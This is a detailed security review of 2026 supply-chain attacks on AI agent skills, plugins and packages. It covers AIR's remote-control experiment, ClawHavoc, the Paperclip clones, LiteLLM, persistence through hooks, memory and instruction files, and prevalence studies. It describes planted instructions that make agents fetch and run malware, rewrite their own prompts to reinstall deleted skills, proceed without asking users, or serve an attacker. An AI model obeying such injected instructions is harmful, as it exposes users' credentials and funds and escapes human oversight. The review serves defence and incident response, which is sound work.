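An attacker needs a component that people will install and that can partly change afterwards. Neither condition takes much effort to meet. In June 2026, *The Story of Skills* described an experiment in which two researchers at AIR, the security company that also took over dead links in skills, planted a remote control channel in a popular collection of skills. They said the preparation took less than an hour.

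### The AIR experiment

Researchers Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo wrote a skill called brand-landingpage. It had the agent interview the user about their brand and then build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. Hoppe (2026) examined the file in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* and found it competently written, with no malicious lines.

The agent had to get Stitch's software kit working before the interview. The skill's instructions were to consult the kit's documentation, treat it as the final authority because the kit was new and still changing, and install the kit if it was missing, without bothering the user. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write the same guide for a young product. The only thing wrong was the documentation's address, at the very end of the file. The domain had Stitch in its name but belonged to AIR, and a reader would have had to know Google's real address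 to notice.

AIR then tried to make the skill look trustworthy. According to The Hacker News, it submitted the skill to a GitHub repository that served as a marketplace, with 156 skills and around 36,000 stars, and the skill was accepted after a few days. Anyone who looked it up there saw the 36,000 stars, although users had given them to the repository as a whole. AIR also tested the skill with scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones that skills.sh uses, and all of them marked it as safe. The scanners examined only the submitted files. Following the link would not have revealed a problem either, because it still led to the genuine Stitch documentation at that point.

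Next, AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, who were probably less likely than programmers to read a SKILL.md before installing it. Once enough people had the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, which AIR used to count about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. The skill's own files had not changed, so scanning them again would have found nothing new.

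The skill meets all three conditions for a remote control channel. AIR could change the documentation page, the skill contained an instruction for the agent to obey it, and nobody had to approve the new version. The agent was supposed to consult the page when it began using the skill, so AIR could have edited the page again to give different orders the next time someone used the skill.

Public evidence confirms the method. The submission and its review left traces on GitHub, and the file was still in the repository when Hoppe wrote about it on 23 September, three months after AIR's report. AIR is the only source for what the page contained on a given day, how many agents followed it and whose agents they were, and it was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills. AIR also claimed that it could have taken full control of every agent, which The Hacker News treats as unconfirmed.

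The 26,000 comes from agents that had read the page, obeyed it and run a script, while AIR's 134,000 for dead links seems to count installs. The 26,000 may include repeat runs by the same person, since The Hacker News doesn't report whether AIR removed duplicates. It also doesn't report how many agents read the new page and refused, so we can't use the 26,000 to work out how often such an order succeeds.

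### A page between the skill and the malware

The Next Web points out that criminals had used the same trick for months before AIR's test. The best-known case is ClawHavoc, a campaign on ClawHub. The security company Koi (2026) discovered it when auditing every skill in the registry and linked 335 skills to the campaign.

At the time, publishing on ClawHub required only a GitHub account at least one week old, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). The attackers chose subjects that people search for, such as cryptocurrency wallets and YouTube summaries, and uploaded many near-identical copies of their skills with a few random characters added to the name. Twenty-nine skills had names that imitated ClawHub itself. Another 28 posed as automatic updaters, so downloading software would look normal.

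Each skill came with professional-looking documentation and a "Prerequisites" section, which said that the skill needed a helper program. Windows users were told to download a password-protected archive. Koi explains that the password kept automated scanners from looking inside. Mac users were told to copy a script from a page on a public text-sharing site and run it. That script fetched a second one from the attackers' server, and the second script fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents.

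For Mac users, the published skill contained only the address of a page. Unit 42 notes that this let the attackers update the malware without modifying the skill. If defenders blocked the server that supplied the malware, the attackers could edit the page to point to another. An auditor who followed the link would see only what the page contained at the time.

Attackers kept using the method after the original campaign. On 17 May 2026, after ClawHub had introduced automated scanning, someone published two skills for users of TradingView, a site for market charts. Unit 42 found the same "prerequisite" step in both, but it led to a page on a different text-sharing site, a new server and a different password stealer. ClawHub's checks passed one of the skills and returned no verdict on the other. Koi had described instructions meant for a person to carry out, but Unit 42 describes the agent as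 following them, so the attack may work even on users who would never paste a stranger's script into a terminal.

Koi also found two skills outside the campaign that gave an attacker more direct control. Both had what looked like a working search of Polymarket, a prediction market, but one line deep in the search code contacted an attacker's server and ran whatever came back. When Koi's researchers queried the server, it returned a command that opens a remote shell, which lets the attacker run commands on the user's machine. Koi thinks the attacker put the line there because reviewers tend to concentrate on installation steps and obvious starting points. A sandbox run that only installed the skill would also have missed it.

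### Clean copies that turn malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign on skills.sh in which the attacker began by publishing harmless skills. On 2 July, someone using the name karli-paperclip registered a domain and a GitHub organisation that imitated those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the tool's entire public repository, including its skills. By 5 July, skills.sh was showing 2,264 installs for one of the copied skills, all of which were still identical to the originals.

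On 6 July, the attacker added malicious code to the program that the skills came with. On 11 July, the attacker made the skills themselves malicious by placing copies of a new setup guide in seven locations. The guide presented the attacker's repository as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents against using the legitimate package. Its first step fetched a program from the attacker's server and ran it. On a Mac or Linux machine, that program searched 127 places, including the settings of AI coding tools, for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent what it found to the attacker.

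A reviewer could easily have missed the guide. The main skill files described legitimate tasks and referred the agent to the guide only when Paperclip had to be installed or started. Skills for planning and for managing agents contained no harmful commands, but they directed the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which led to the guide. Legitimate skills also load in stages, so an auditor has to follow every reference between files and between skills.

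Because skills.sh installs from GitHub, the attacker could change the files while keeping the existing listing and its install count. On the day the skills became malicious, they ranked eighth on the site's trending list, with 46,600 installs across six of them.

Zenity noticed the family on 1 August. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed it within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then the counters showed more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity stresses that this total may count the same user repeatedly, because it adds up the counters of many skills, several of which refer to one another. Anyone who installed a skill before 11 July and never updated it had clean skill files. The guide could do harm only if the agent opened and followed it. The number of victims is unknown and could be a small fraction of the total.

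The same attacker also published two packages containing much the same password stealer on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, whereas the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks. In this case, a setup guide written in ordinary language gave the attacker far more time than recognisable malware in a package did, though one attacker's experience is weak evidence for comparing the two registries.

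ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes TrojanPony, a campaign that AIR says has been running since July. Its operators copy well-known skills and plugins, add words such as "improved" to the names and include malware in the package. On Windows, the package starts a genuine, signed update program, which loads a malicious file placed beside it. The infection survives a restart and can download more modules. AIR found the malware in 487 public repositories on 26 November. Twenty belonged to a legitimate developer. The attackers had stolen that developer's access token, a credential that lets software act for an account.

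### A stolen right to publish

An attacker with a stolen token can release a malicious version of a trusted component under its real name instead of imitating it. This happened in March 2026 to LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use many companies' models. Agent frameworks and MCP servers often include it as a transitive dependency, so people can have it installed without knowing.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that attackers published two malicious versions of the package on PyPI on 24 March. They were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The attackers had bypassed the project's normal release process and uploaded the files directly, so the public source code on GitHub never changed and reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

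The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a much less widely used security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran to check software for known vulnerabilities. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to 19 March, when someone with stolen credentials published a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also pointed 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's ready-made build step to malicious code, so projects that requested one of those versions by its label got the attacker's code instead. That code collected credentials from the build systems where it ran. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the malicious LiteLLM releases to a token exposed in this way.

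The malicious LiteLLM code first collected passwords, keys and cloud credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. It then installed a background service to receive commands. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* found that the service registered itself as "System Telemetry Service", waited five minutes and then requested a download link from a server about every 50 minutes. If it received one, it downloaded and ran the file. The code ignored any link to YouTube, which would have let the operator easily keep the machines idle. Where it could, the malware also spread through Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and installed the same service on each.

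In the first version, the malicious code ran only when a program used LiteLLM's proxy component, while in the second it ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for an unrelated program. PyPI describes the malware more simply as running on install. The difference matters to anyone who finds the first version on a machine and has to decide whether the malicious code ever ran. Datadog Security Labs advises treating the machine as compromised unless you can prove that the code didn't run.

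Trend Micro attributes the discovery to luck: a bug in the malware kept starting new processes until the machine crashed, and somebody investigated. It also reports that the package was downloaded about 3.4 million times in a single day. At an even rate, that would be roughly 95,000 downloads in 40 minutes, but the figure covers every version, so it isn't a count of infections.

People who installed LiteLLM during those 40 minutes without pinning it to a specific version could receive a malicious one, as could anyone whose other software installed it unpinned. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software with everything it needs, was unaffected because its dependencies were pinned. LiteLLM (2026) later reported no signs of tampering in the previous 20 versions, so pinning to any of those would have avoided the malicious releases.

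### Many agents working for one operator

An attacker can also exploit agents without stealing passwords. The skill letssendit, one of five that Unit 42 reported to ClawHub, recruited agents for a cryptocurrency scheme. Its SKILL.md file contained instructions for each agent to send some Solana, an established cryptocurrency, to the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token called SENDIT at its lowest price before giving any to the agents. The token would then go on public sale, and outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. The operator could sell as the price rose, leave later buyers with the losses and repeat the scheme from another wallet.

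The scheme depended on a group of agents, which the operator coordinated through a website. It resembles the "opt-in botnet" that Irregular feared on Moltbook, except that these agents were spending their users' money. Unit 42 calls the case novel but doesn't report how many agents took part or how much they paid, so its account is better evidence of how the scheme was designed than of how much damage it did. Unit 42 also doesn't make clear whether the website could give agents new instructions or only prompted them to carry out the steps already in the skill.

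### Earlier trust, later control

Most of these attackers relied on an earlier assessment of different content. Scanners cleared brand-landingpage while its link still led to Google's documentation. The Paperclip clones had collected installs as exact copies of legitimate skills, and LiteLLM's attackers used the reputation its real maintainers had built. Stars, install counts and scan results stay with a component's name when its content changes, so later users see them next to files or linked pages that nobody has reviewed.

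ClawHavoc fits this pattern less closely. Its publishers started with almost no reputation, and their skills contained the suspicious step from the beginning, but they could choose the malware later. With letssendit, the files didn't need to change, because a user who installed the skill had in effect agreed to payments that the agent would make later.

The cases differ more in what the attacker could do once the first attack had succeeded:

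| Case | What happened first | Could new orders follow? |
|---|---|---|
| AIR's skill | Sent AIR an email address | Yes, whenever the agent read the page again |
| ClawHavoc, most skills | Stole passwords and wallets | Not through the page, once the malware had arrived |
| ClawHavoc, some updaters | Installed the same malware | Yes, through a scheduled task |
| Polymarket skills | Opened a remote shell | Yes, directly |
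| Paperclip clones | Stole credentials | Only if something triggered the download again |
| TrojanPony | Installed a password stealer | Yes, as further modules |
| letssendit | Collected cryptocurrency | Unclear |
| LiteLLM | Stole credentials | Yes, about every 50 minutes |

The Paperclip clones are the hardest to classify because the attacker could have made them run anything but, as far as anyone observed, used them only for one-time theft. They fetched their program from the attacker's server each time, so the attacker could change it there. But the version built into the copied application ran only once in each working folder, then left a marker and did not run there again. Every server reply that Zenity Labs captured contained the same password stealer.

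One-time theft may be just as serious. A stolen credential works until its owner replaces it, and it can give access to systems the original malware never reached. The attackers who compromised Trivy on 19 March used the credentials they collected to tamper with npm packages the next day, and were publishing under LiteLLM's name by 24 March.

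## Why do channels survive updates and removal?

Deleting a skill removes the files in its folder, but not anything the skill has written elsewhere on the machine or copies other people made. Updating to a clean version has the same limits, because an update replaces the skill's own files and little else.

### Schedules and hooks on one machine

The simplest thing a removed skill can leave behind is a scheduled job, a command that the operating system runs at set times. Unit 42 lists auto-updaters among the early malicious skills on ClawHub. These fetched malware and registered a job with cron, the standard scheduler on Mac and Linux. Because the operating system ran the job, it kept the command-and-control channel open after the user removed the skill. A server behind those early campaigns was still active more than three months after researchers first exposed it, so a leftover job could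 still have had a server to contact.

Such skills are easy to build. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate malicious skills for testing scanners. Of these, 161 contained code meant to survive in places such as the machine's schedules and startup files, and 144 of the 161 showed the intended behaviour when an agent used them in a sandbox. The model could rewrite a failed skill up to three times, so the figure is weak evidence of how often such a skill would succeed against a real user.

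A session-start hook does the same job inside the harness. Guo and colleagues also collected 703 malicious skills that attackers published on ClawHub. One of them, project-init, had a setup script that added such a hook to Claude Code's settings file. Every new session then fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never invoked project-init again. The harness reads the hook from the settings file, so deleting the skill's folder doesn't disable it. This method was rare. Only 12 of the 703 skills targeted the agent's own sessions, identity, goals or order of instructions, and most of the others delivered ordinary malware.

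Many session-start hooks are harmless. Tenable, a security company, notes that developers use them to set up their working environment, load credentials and check tool versions. A malicious hook can look like any of these, so an auditor has to trace each hook to the code it runs and find out where that code comes from.

Hooks can also spread. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in May 2026, compromised about 323 npm packages. The worm added a session-start hook for Claude Code and a task that the code editor VS Code runs when someone opens the project folder. The hook and task ran a program that collects credentials, and they searched the disk for other projects to copy themselves into. Uninstalling the npm package would have left the hook, the task and their copies in place.

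A project's settings file is often copied along with its code, so the hook could reach people who had never installed the package. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* reports that when a developer downloads an affected project and opens it in Claude Code, the hook starts the credential-stealing program, which checks more than 130 file locations, and nothing appears in the terminal. Backslash Security reports that the worm added its files to the GitHub branches (parallel versions of a project) it could reach. Cleaning only the main branch is therefore not enough, because a developer who switches to an older branch may get the hook back. Sonar and Backslash sell security products.

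A hook is a remote control channel if it fetches its code again each time it runs, as project-init's did. A hook that reruns the same credential-stealing code only repeats the theft.

Even one changed setting can be enough to keep a channel open. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) cites a flaw that Check Point Research found in Claude Code, which let a project's settings change where the harness sent its requests to the model. All of that traffic, including the tokens that identify the user, then went to the attacker's server. The attacker could presumably also have answered in the model's place, and the harness acts on the tool calls in those answers.

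### Instruction files and memory

OpenClaw trusts every instruction file it reloads without checking for tampering, as Zhang, Wei and colleagues point out in *AgentWorm* (2026). A line that a skill adds to one of these files therefore takes effect even in sessions that don't use the skill, which is why Li and colleagues conclude that removing a malicious skill does not repair the damage.

Memory files have the same weakness. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes test cases in which a skill adds a section called "Operational Preferences" to the agent's memory. At the next start, the agent mistakes the section for its own notes. A typical entry is an instruction to display configuration files in full, including passwords. In other cases, the agent reads a document containing a short directive such as "include secrets: true",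 treats the directive as information and saves it in a summary.

A fixed instruction is a channel only if it points to content that someone else can edit, as Moltbook's heartbeat entry did. That entry was in HEARTBEAT.md, so if a user deleted Moltbook's files from the skills folder but forgot the entry, the agent would still have followed the site's instructions.

Some skills resist removal more directly. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* mentions one that contained instructions for the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it.

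An agent may also rebuild a deleted skill by finding its steps in an old transcript, a cached file or its memory, writing them out again and registering the result as a working tool. In *OBLIVION*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 88 such cases in a simulated workspace, and with no defence the deleted skill came back in all of them. The researchers had made sure that enough material remained, so the result shows that rebuilding is possible, but not how often it happens.

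Their defence clears traces of the skill from the registry, memory, files, transcripts and tool descriptions. It then tracks anything derived from traces it missed, and can block the agent from saving it in a permanent or usable form. The agent can still read old transcripts, because many harmless tasks require it. With this defence, the skill came back in 10 of the 88 cases, and no harmless tasks were blocked. An earlier version with simpler rules let the skill come back in 66.

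Some agents write new skills from records of their past work, so the effects of a poisoned record can also persist in a skill after the record is deleted. *SkillJack* (2026) tested this on 25 tasks. The agent broke its rules in 17 tasks when the poisoned record was directly in the model's context, in 10 when the context held only a skill derived from the record, and in 8 after the researchers deleted the record. The skill was less effective than the record, but deleting the record made little difference to it, although 25 tasks are too few for a precise rate.

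### Chains of trust and careless updates

A component's files may be only the first link in a chain. Red Hat describes a skill that invokes a command, which calls a script, which reaches an MCP server. The user agreed to one installation and was never asked about the other links, each of which may belong to someone different. Updating the skill, even to a carefully reviewed version, doesn't change the server, whose owner can still alter its answers. If two skills use the same script, deleting one leaves the server reachable through the other.

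Updates can open a channel as well as fail to close one, because a changed skill keeps the approval the user gave its earlier version. Red Hat reported in August 2026 that Claude Code plugins had no version pinning or content hash, and that rerunning the installation fetched whatever was then on the project's default branch. It advises plugin authors to direct users to a fixed release instead.

Orca Security, a cloud security vendor, found two related flaws in a prominent skills marketplace that it doesn't name. The marketplace's update command updated every installed skill at once. A user who wanted one fix had to accept the newest version of every other skill, and couldn't review the changes or stay on an older version. Installing a skill also overwrote any existing skill of the same name without warning, even if the two came from different authors.

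Orca published a harmless-looking skill that told the agent to install a second one, with usage reporting switched off. The second skill used the name flaw to replace a widely used one that the marketplace's operator maintained. A user who became suspicious and deleted the first skill would still have had the malicious replacement, under a name they had good reason to trust. Orca's test skills reported back from real users' machines, so the attack worked outside the laboratory. Orca's account is undated, and the operator may have fixed the flaws since.

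### Copies, forks and mirrors

Many people copy a skill's files into their own project, or fork the author's project (make a separate copy of it on GitHub), instead of installing the skill through a marketplace's updater. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) matched 2,462 software-engineering skills in GitHub projects to originals on skills.sh and found that developers had copied 1,841 of them almost word for word. Developers never edited 1,295 of the copies after adopting them, and about 40% of those missed at least one later change to the original. Editing a copy didn't usually bring it up to date either. Of the 689 copies where both the copy and the original had changed, 429 had diverged from the original.

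A malicious change to the original's files doesn't affect a copy, but a change to a web page that the copy reads still can. The copy also misses any release that removes a dangerous link.

In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) studied how individual sentences spread through 1.53 million distinct English-language skills. They looked for instructions that reduce human oversight, such as telling the agent to go ahead without asking. They did not measure control channels. To trace copying, they grouped near-identical skills into families and treated the earliest version in each as the original.

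A few originals accounted for much of the spread. Half of all copies of skills with an oversight instruction came from 2.4% of the families that contained one, and half of all occurrences of these instructions came from 960 of 86,048 different wordings. Of the edited copies, 93.4% kept the original's oversight instructions unchanged. These skills were not copied more often than others, though, since they made up 5.8% of distinct skills and 5.4% of all skills when every copy is counted.

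A sentence containing a web address may spread in a similar way, but the study doesn't establish that. Someone adapting a skill may have more reason to change an address, for example to point to their own documentation, than to change a rule about asking permission. If the pattern holds, correcting a small number of popular originals would protect many future users but do little to fix the copies that already exist.

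Deleting a skill from the registry does not remove the copies users have already installed. The harness reads an installed skill from the user's disk without checking whether the registry still lists it. Li and colleagues found no mechanism in the skills framework for passing a withdrawal on to installed copies. The Next Web notes that after the fake Paperclip skills were taken down, anyone who had already installed one had to remove it by hand.

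Deleted skills also reappear. Snyk's *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes attackers republishing the same malicious skill under new names or new authors. When collecting samples for their benchmark, Guo and colleagues searched mirrors of ClawHub, which keep their own copies of its skills. They also used the file history of GitHub projects to recover skills that registries had already removed. Anyone with access to the same sources could do the same.

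### An invented example

Suppose a developer publishes a skill for writing release notes. Before each use, it has the agent read and follow a style guide on the developer's website. Three teams copy the skill into their own repositories. Team A changes nothing. Team B renames the skill and rewrites most of it but keeps the link. Team C pastes the guide's text into the skill and removes the link. The registry then deletes the original.

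| Version of the skill | What changed | Does it still contact the website? |
|---|---|---|
| Registry's original | Deleted | No, and nobody can install it from there |
| Copy already installed from the registry | Nothing | Yes, at every use |
| Team A's copy | Nothing | Yes, at every use |
| Team B's copy | Name and most of the text | Yes, at every use |
| Team C's copy | Saved text in place of the link | No |

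Searching for the skill's name or comparing file hashes would miss Team B's copy, but searching for the website's address would find it. Team C still has whatever advice the guide contained on the day they copied it, but the developer can no longer change that advice.

Team C's agents could still be contacting the website for another reason. If someone on the team had tried the original skill first, the skill might have added a line to the project's AGENTS.md instructing the agent to read the style guide at the start of each session. Replacing the link inside the skill would leave that line unchanged.

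Taking the website offline would cut off every copy at once, including copies nobody knows about, but only while the developer kept the domain.

### What a complete removal must cover

| What to cover | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Component | Its folder, and any packages, plugins, MCP servers or other skills it brought in |
| Hooks | Hooks in the user's settings and in each project's, startup tasks in code editors, and any changed security setting or model address |
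| Schedules | The operating system's scheduled jobs, background services and the agent's own periodic wake-ups |
| Instruction files | Lines that nobody can account for in files such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and HEARTBEAT.md |
| Memory | Saved notes, records of past work and any skills that the agent wrote from them |
| Copies | Other machines, projects, branches, forks and backups |
| Credentials | Every password, key and token that the component or the agent could read |

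Matsuoka argues that responders have to find and reset every place where an agent keeps lasting information. He warns that an ordinary rollback can restore the dormant instruction, so a backup needs to date from before the installation. Settings that synchronise between machines can also reintroduce it. Comparing the current files with a version from before the installation is safer than reading them for suspicious lines, because a malicious line may look like a routine preference.

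Responders should stop the agent, disconnect the machine, and save the transcripts and logs elsewhere before deleting anything. They should revoke the old credentials immediately, from a clean machine. They should keep new credentials off the affected machine until they have removed the hooks and schedules, because a hook like Mini Shai-Hulud's would steal the replacements at the start of the next session.

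The list of credentials known to be stolen will often be incomplete, so replacing only those may not be enough. Many programs receive their keys through environment variables, which are values the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Li and colleagues note that a script can read these without leaving any trace of file access.

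## How common are such channels?

A rough guess is that between 3% and 21% of skills on ClawHub had a remote control channel in early 2026, and that most of these skills were not malicious. This guess relies on the closest figures, because none of the studies reviewed counted channels as the three-part test defines them. Researchers instead counted skills they judged malicious, skills that scanners flagged, and skills that depend on something outside their own files. Their results range from 0.16% to more than half of all skills, mostly because they measured different things.

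### Malicious skills

Koi audited the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious, or 11.9%. At about the same time, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk examined 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub, and confirmed only 76 as malicious, or 1.9%. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports that the team ran automated scanners over the skills and then checked the flagged ones by hand.

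The two teams may have seen largely the same activity. Snyk's scanners flagged a suspicious download in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, close to Koi's share. ClawHavoc, the campaign behind most of Koi's 341 skills, relied on such downloads. But Snyk's count of 76 includes only skills that a person confirmed, and the team says the true total was higher.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a far lower rate in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from two other registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP. They searched the files for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates, and ran each candidate in a sandbox with fake credentials. Two of the researchers reviewed by hand the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the skills collected. The registries removed all 157.

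That figure is a minimum, because the team never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. It also covers only intentional abuse, so it would exclude a skill like Moltbook's, whose owner meant no harm, however much control the skill gave away. Each sandbox run lasted at most 60 seconds, so AIR's brand-landingpage skill would probably have passed if tested while its link still led to the genuine documentation.

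Counts of malicious skills also include one-time password thieves, which are not channels.

VirusTotal has published two more numbers that people may mistake for rates. In February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills detected within a few days, some of which delivered remote access tools. Without a total, this count can't be converted to a percentage. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) gives a total of 35,878 skills, but these were submitted by people who may well have chosen skills they already suspected, so the malicious share of these submissions is weak evidence of the share in any registry.

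| Study | Date of data | Sample | Method | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | About February 2026 | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Audit of the whole registry | Skills judged malicious | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 2026 | 3,984 skills, mostly on ClawHub | Scanners, then manual checks | Confirmed malicious skills | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 skills from two registries | Pattern search, sandbox run, manual review | Intentional abuse seen in behaviour or code | 0.16% |
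| Holzbauer and colleagues, scanners | Early 2026 | Parts of a set of 238,180 skills | Several scanners, compared | Any skill that a scanner flagged | 3.79–41.93% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues, context | Early 2026 | 2,887 flagged pairs of skill and project | Comparison with the surrounding project | Pairs that still looked suspicious | 0.52% |
| VirusTotal | Published October 2026 | 35,878 submitted skills | Analysis of submissions | Malicious skills, including ones with hidden instructions | No registry rate |

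### Scanner alerts

In a larger study that included the check for hijackable repositories, Holzbauer and colleagues collected results from the scanners that ClawHub and skills.sh use and ran two more tools. The share of skills flagged ranged from 3.79%, by the security company Socket's scanner on skills.sh, to 41.93%, by OpenClaw's own scanner on ClawHub. Cisco's scanner, which they ran on both registries, flagged 16.74% of skills on ClawHub and 14.04% on skills.sh, so the choice of scanner seems to matter more than the choice of registry.

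The scanners also disagreed about which skills were dangerous. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these (31%), but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one. All five flagged just 33 skills (0.12%), so the estimated share of dangerous skills depends heavily on how many scanners have to agree.

Counting by project instead of by skill raises the rate further. On skills.sh, 19.29% of skills had at least one scanner alert. But a GitHub project can hold dozens of skills, and 45.89% of projects contained at least one flagged skill. Among projects with more than 1,000 installs, the share was 61.40%, probably because they contain more skills.

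The 0.52% is the share of strongly flagged skills that still looked suspicious on a closer look, not the malicious share of all 238,180 skills. Holzbauer and colleagues started with skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had rated as high risk. They randomly sampled 3,000 of these, each paired with the GitHub project it came from, and managed to copy the project in 2,887 cases. They then used a language model to assess whether each skill fitted its project and whether the project itself looked malicious. Of these 2,887 pairs, 15 still looked suspicious.

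This step could not cover ClawHub, where ClawHavoc and several other campaigns took place, because its skills don't come with a GitHub project to compare them with. A copied project could also defeat the comparison. The fake Paperclip skills came with a copy of the real tool's entire repository, so skill and project would have matched well.

Two researchers checked 20 of the flagged projects by hand. Two of the projects had disappeared, and the researchers judged the other 18 benign. This supports the view that most alerts are false alarms, though 18 is a small number. It is weaker evidence about remote control channels, because an honest project can contain a skill that follows instructions from a web page.

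Some of the confusion comes from how companies present their results. Snyk (2026) claimed in the title of its February announcement that its study had found prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. In the study, 1,467 skills (36.82%) had a security flaw of any severity, including flaws as ordinary as careless handling of an API key. The scanners found prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills. The announcement also says 10.9% of ClawHub skills had passwords or keys written into them, whereas Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report 0.7%. The announcement may contain a copying error, since 10.9% is also the figure for suspicious downloads.

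### Skills that depend on something outside

AIR instead counted the skills that depended on an outside resource it considered untrusted, and reported 17,822 out of 142,836 (12.5%).

This figure measures exposure, since each of those skills relies on something a third party could change, though the third party may be honest and never change it. It may still be a better guide to how common these channels are than any count of malicious skills because, like the three-part test, it includes a path whether or not anyone has abused it. For example, AIR's count includes skills that link to a clean page, which Koi's leaves out.

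AIR's figure could be too high. An untrusted resource will usually meet the first condition of the test, but the agent may not follow the content, or something may check it first. The figure could also be too low, because a resource that AIR trusted can become a channel if a reputable company changes its documentation or loses control of its domain. AIR sells protection against this kind of risk and had to decide what "untrusted" meant, so another company could get a quite different number from the same skills.

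PromptArmor's figure of 52.1% is based on a much looser definition, which includes any skill with an external package or URL. Of its 1,046,413 skills, 522,456 contained an external URL. But 65,269 skills had placeholder or example addresses, and 82,084 had links to documentation or reference pages, which the agent may or may not open. PromptArmor also found 133,074 skills that used external packages, which are not channels if they are pinned. A skill can appear in more than one of these groups.

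Snyk's category of "unverifiable dependencies" is the narrowest of these measures. It covers skills that fetch outside content when they run and then execute it or load it as instructions, and it closely resembles Snyk's W012 warning about URLs that control an agent. Snyk's scanners found this in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and in two of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use Moltbook's heartbeat as their example, so they clearly had the same problem in mind.

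On ClawHub, 2.9% is a little over 100 skills. The category also covered 21% of the 76 confirmed malicious skills, or about 16. Most skills with this kind of path were therefore not among those Snyk had confirmed as malicious.

Snyk put skills that fetch and process third-party content, such as web pages and social media posts, in a separate category, which covered 17.7% of ClawHub skills. Some of these are also channels, because the agent may take guidance from what it reads. The range at the start of this section runs from about 3%, if none of them are channels, to about 21%, if all of them are and the two categories don't overlap. It assumes that the scanners were roughly right and ignores any check a change might have to pass before it reaches the agent. AIR's 12.5% falls inside the range, but AIR used a different sample and definition, so this may be a coincidence.

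There is even less evidence about components other than skills. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) summarises an analysis by the security company Noma of hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills. Noma points out that skills are usually static files updated by hand, whereas an MCP server set to the "latest" version fetches new code every time the agent loads it. Such a server is a remote control channel unless somebody checks each version first. Noma measured what the components could do, such as run code, so its percentages don't show how many servers are set to "latest".

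Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82% (apparently of the MCP servers Ox Security had flagged) were malicious in the first version Ox saw. This suggests that only a minority of attackers begin with a clean version, as the Paperclip cloner did, though their real share could be larger because they are harder to catch.

### A few accounts behind most malicious skills

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. The skills came from 50 accounts, but two accounts had published 569 of them (81%). In 607 of the skills (86.3%), the malware was a separate program, often a variant of "openclaw-agent", that the skill listed as a prerequisite. Of the 703 skills, 247 targeted cryptocurrency, and a single account had published 78% of those.

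Only 12 of the 703 targeted the agent's own control layer. One was project-init, the skill with the session-start hook. Two others, moltbookagent and publish-dist, had a script that rewrote the agent's prompt so that the agent's purpose was to serve the attacker and recruit other agents. Another forced the agent to give one fixed reply and otherwise only run commands.

Of these four, only project-init is clearly a remote control channel, so the 12 are not a count of channels. Guo and colleagues sorted the skills by the harm they did, and their category for running remote code includes even a single download. Some of the other 691 may have installed malware that opened a channel.

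The collection method probably exaggerates the concentration. It started with public reports of malicious skills and then added others by the same accounts, which favours prolific attackers who had already been caught. There was also no total to compare the 703 with, so the collection can't give a rate.

But samples gathered in other ways are concentrated too. Liu and colleagues attribute 54.1% of their 157 skills to one actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands. Without that actor, their rate falls from 0.16% to about 0.07%. Koi linked 335 of its 341 skills to ClawHavoc, and without them the malicious share of ClawHub falls from 11.9% to about 0.2%.

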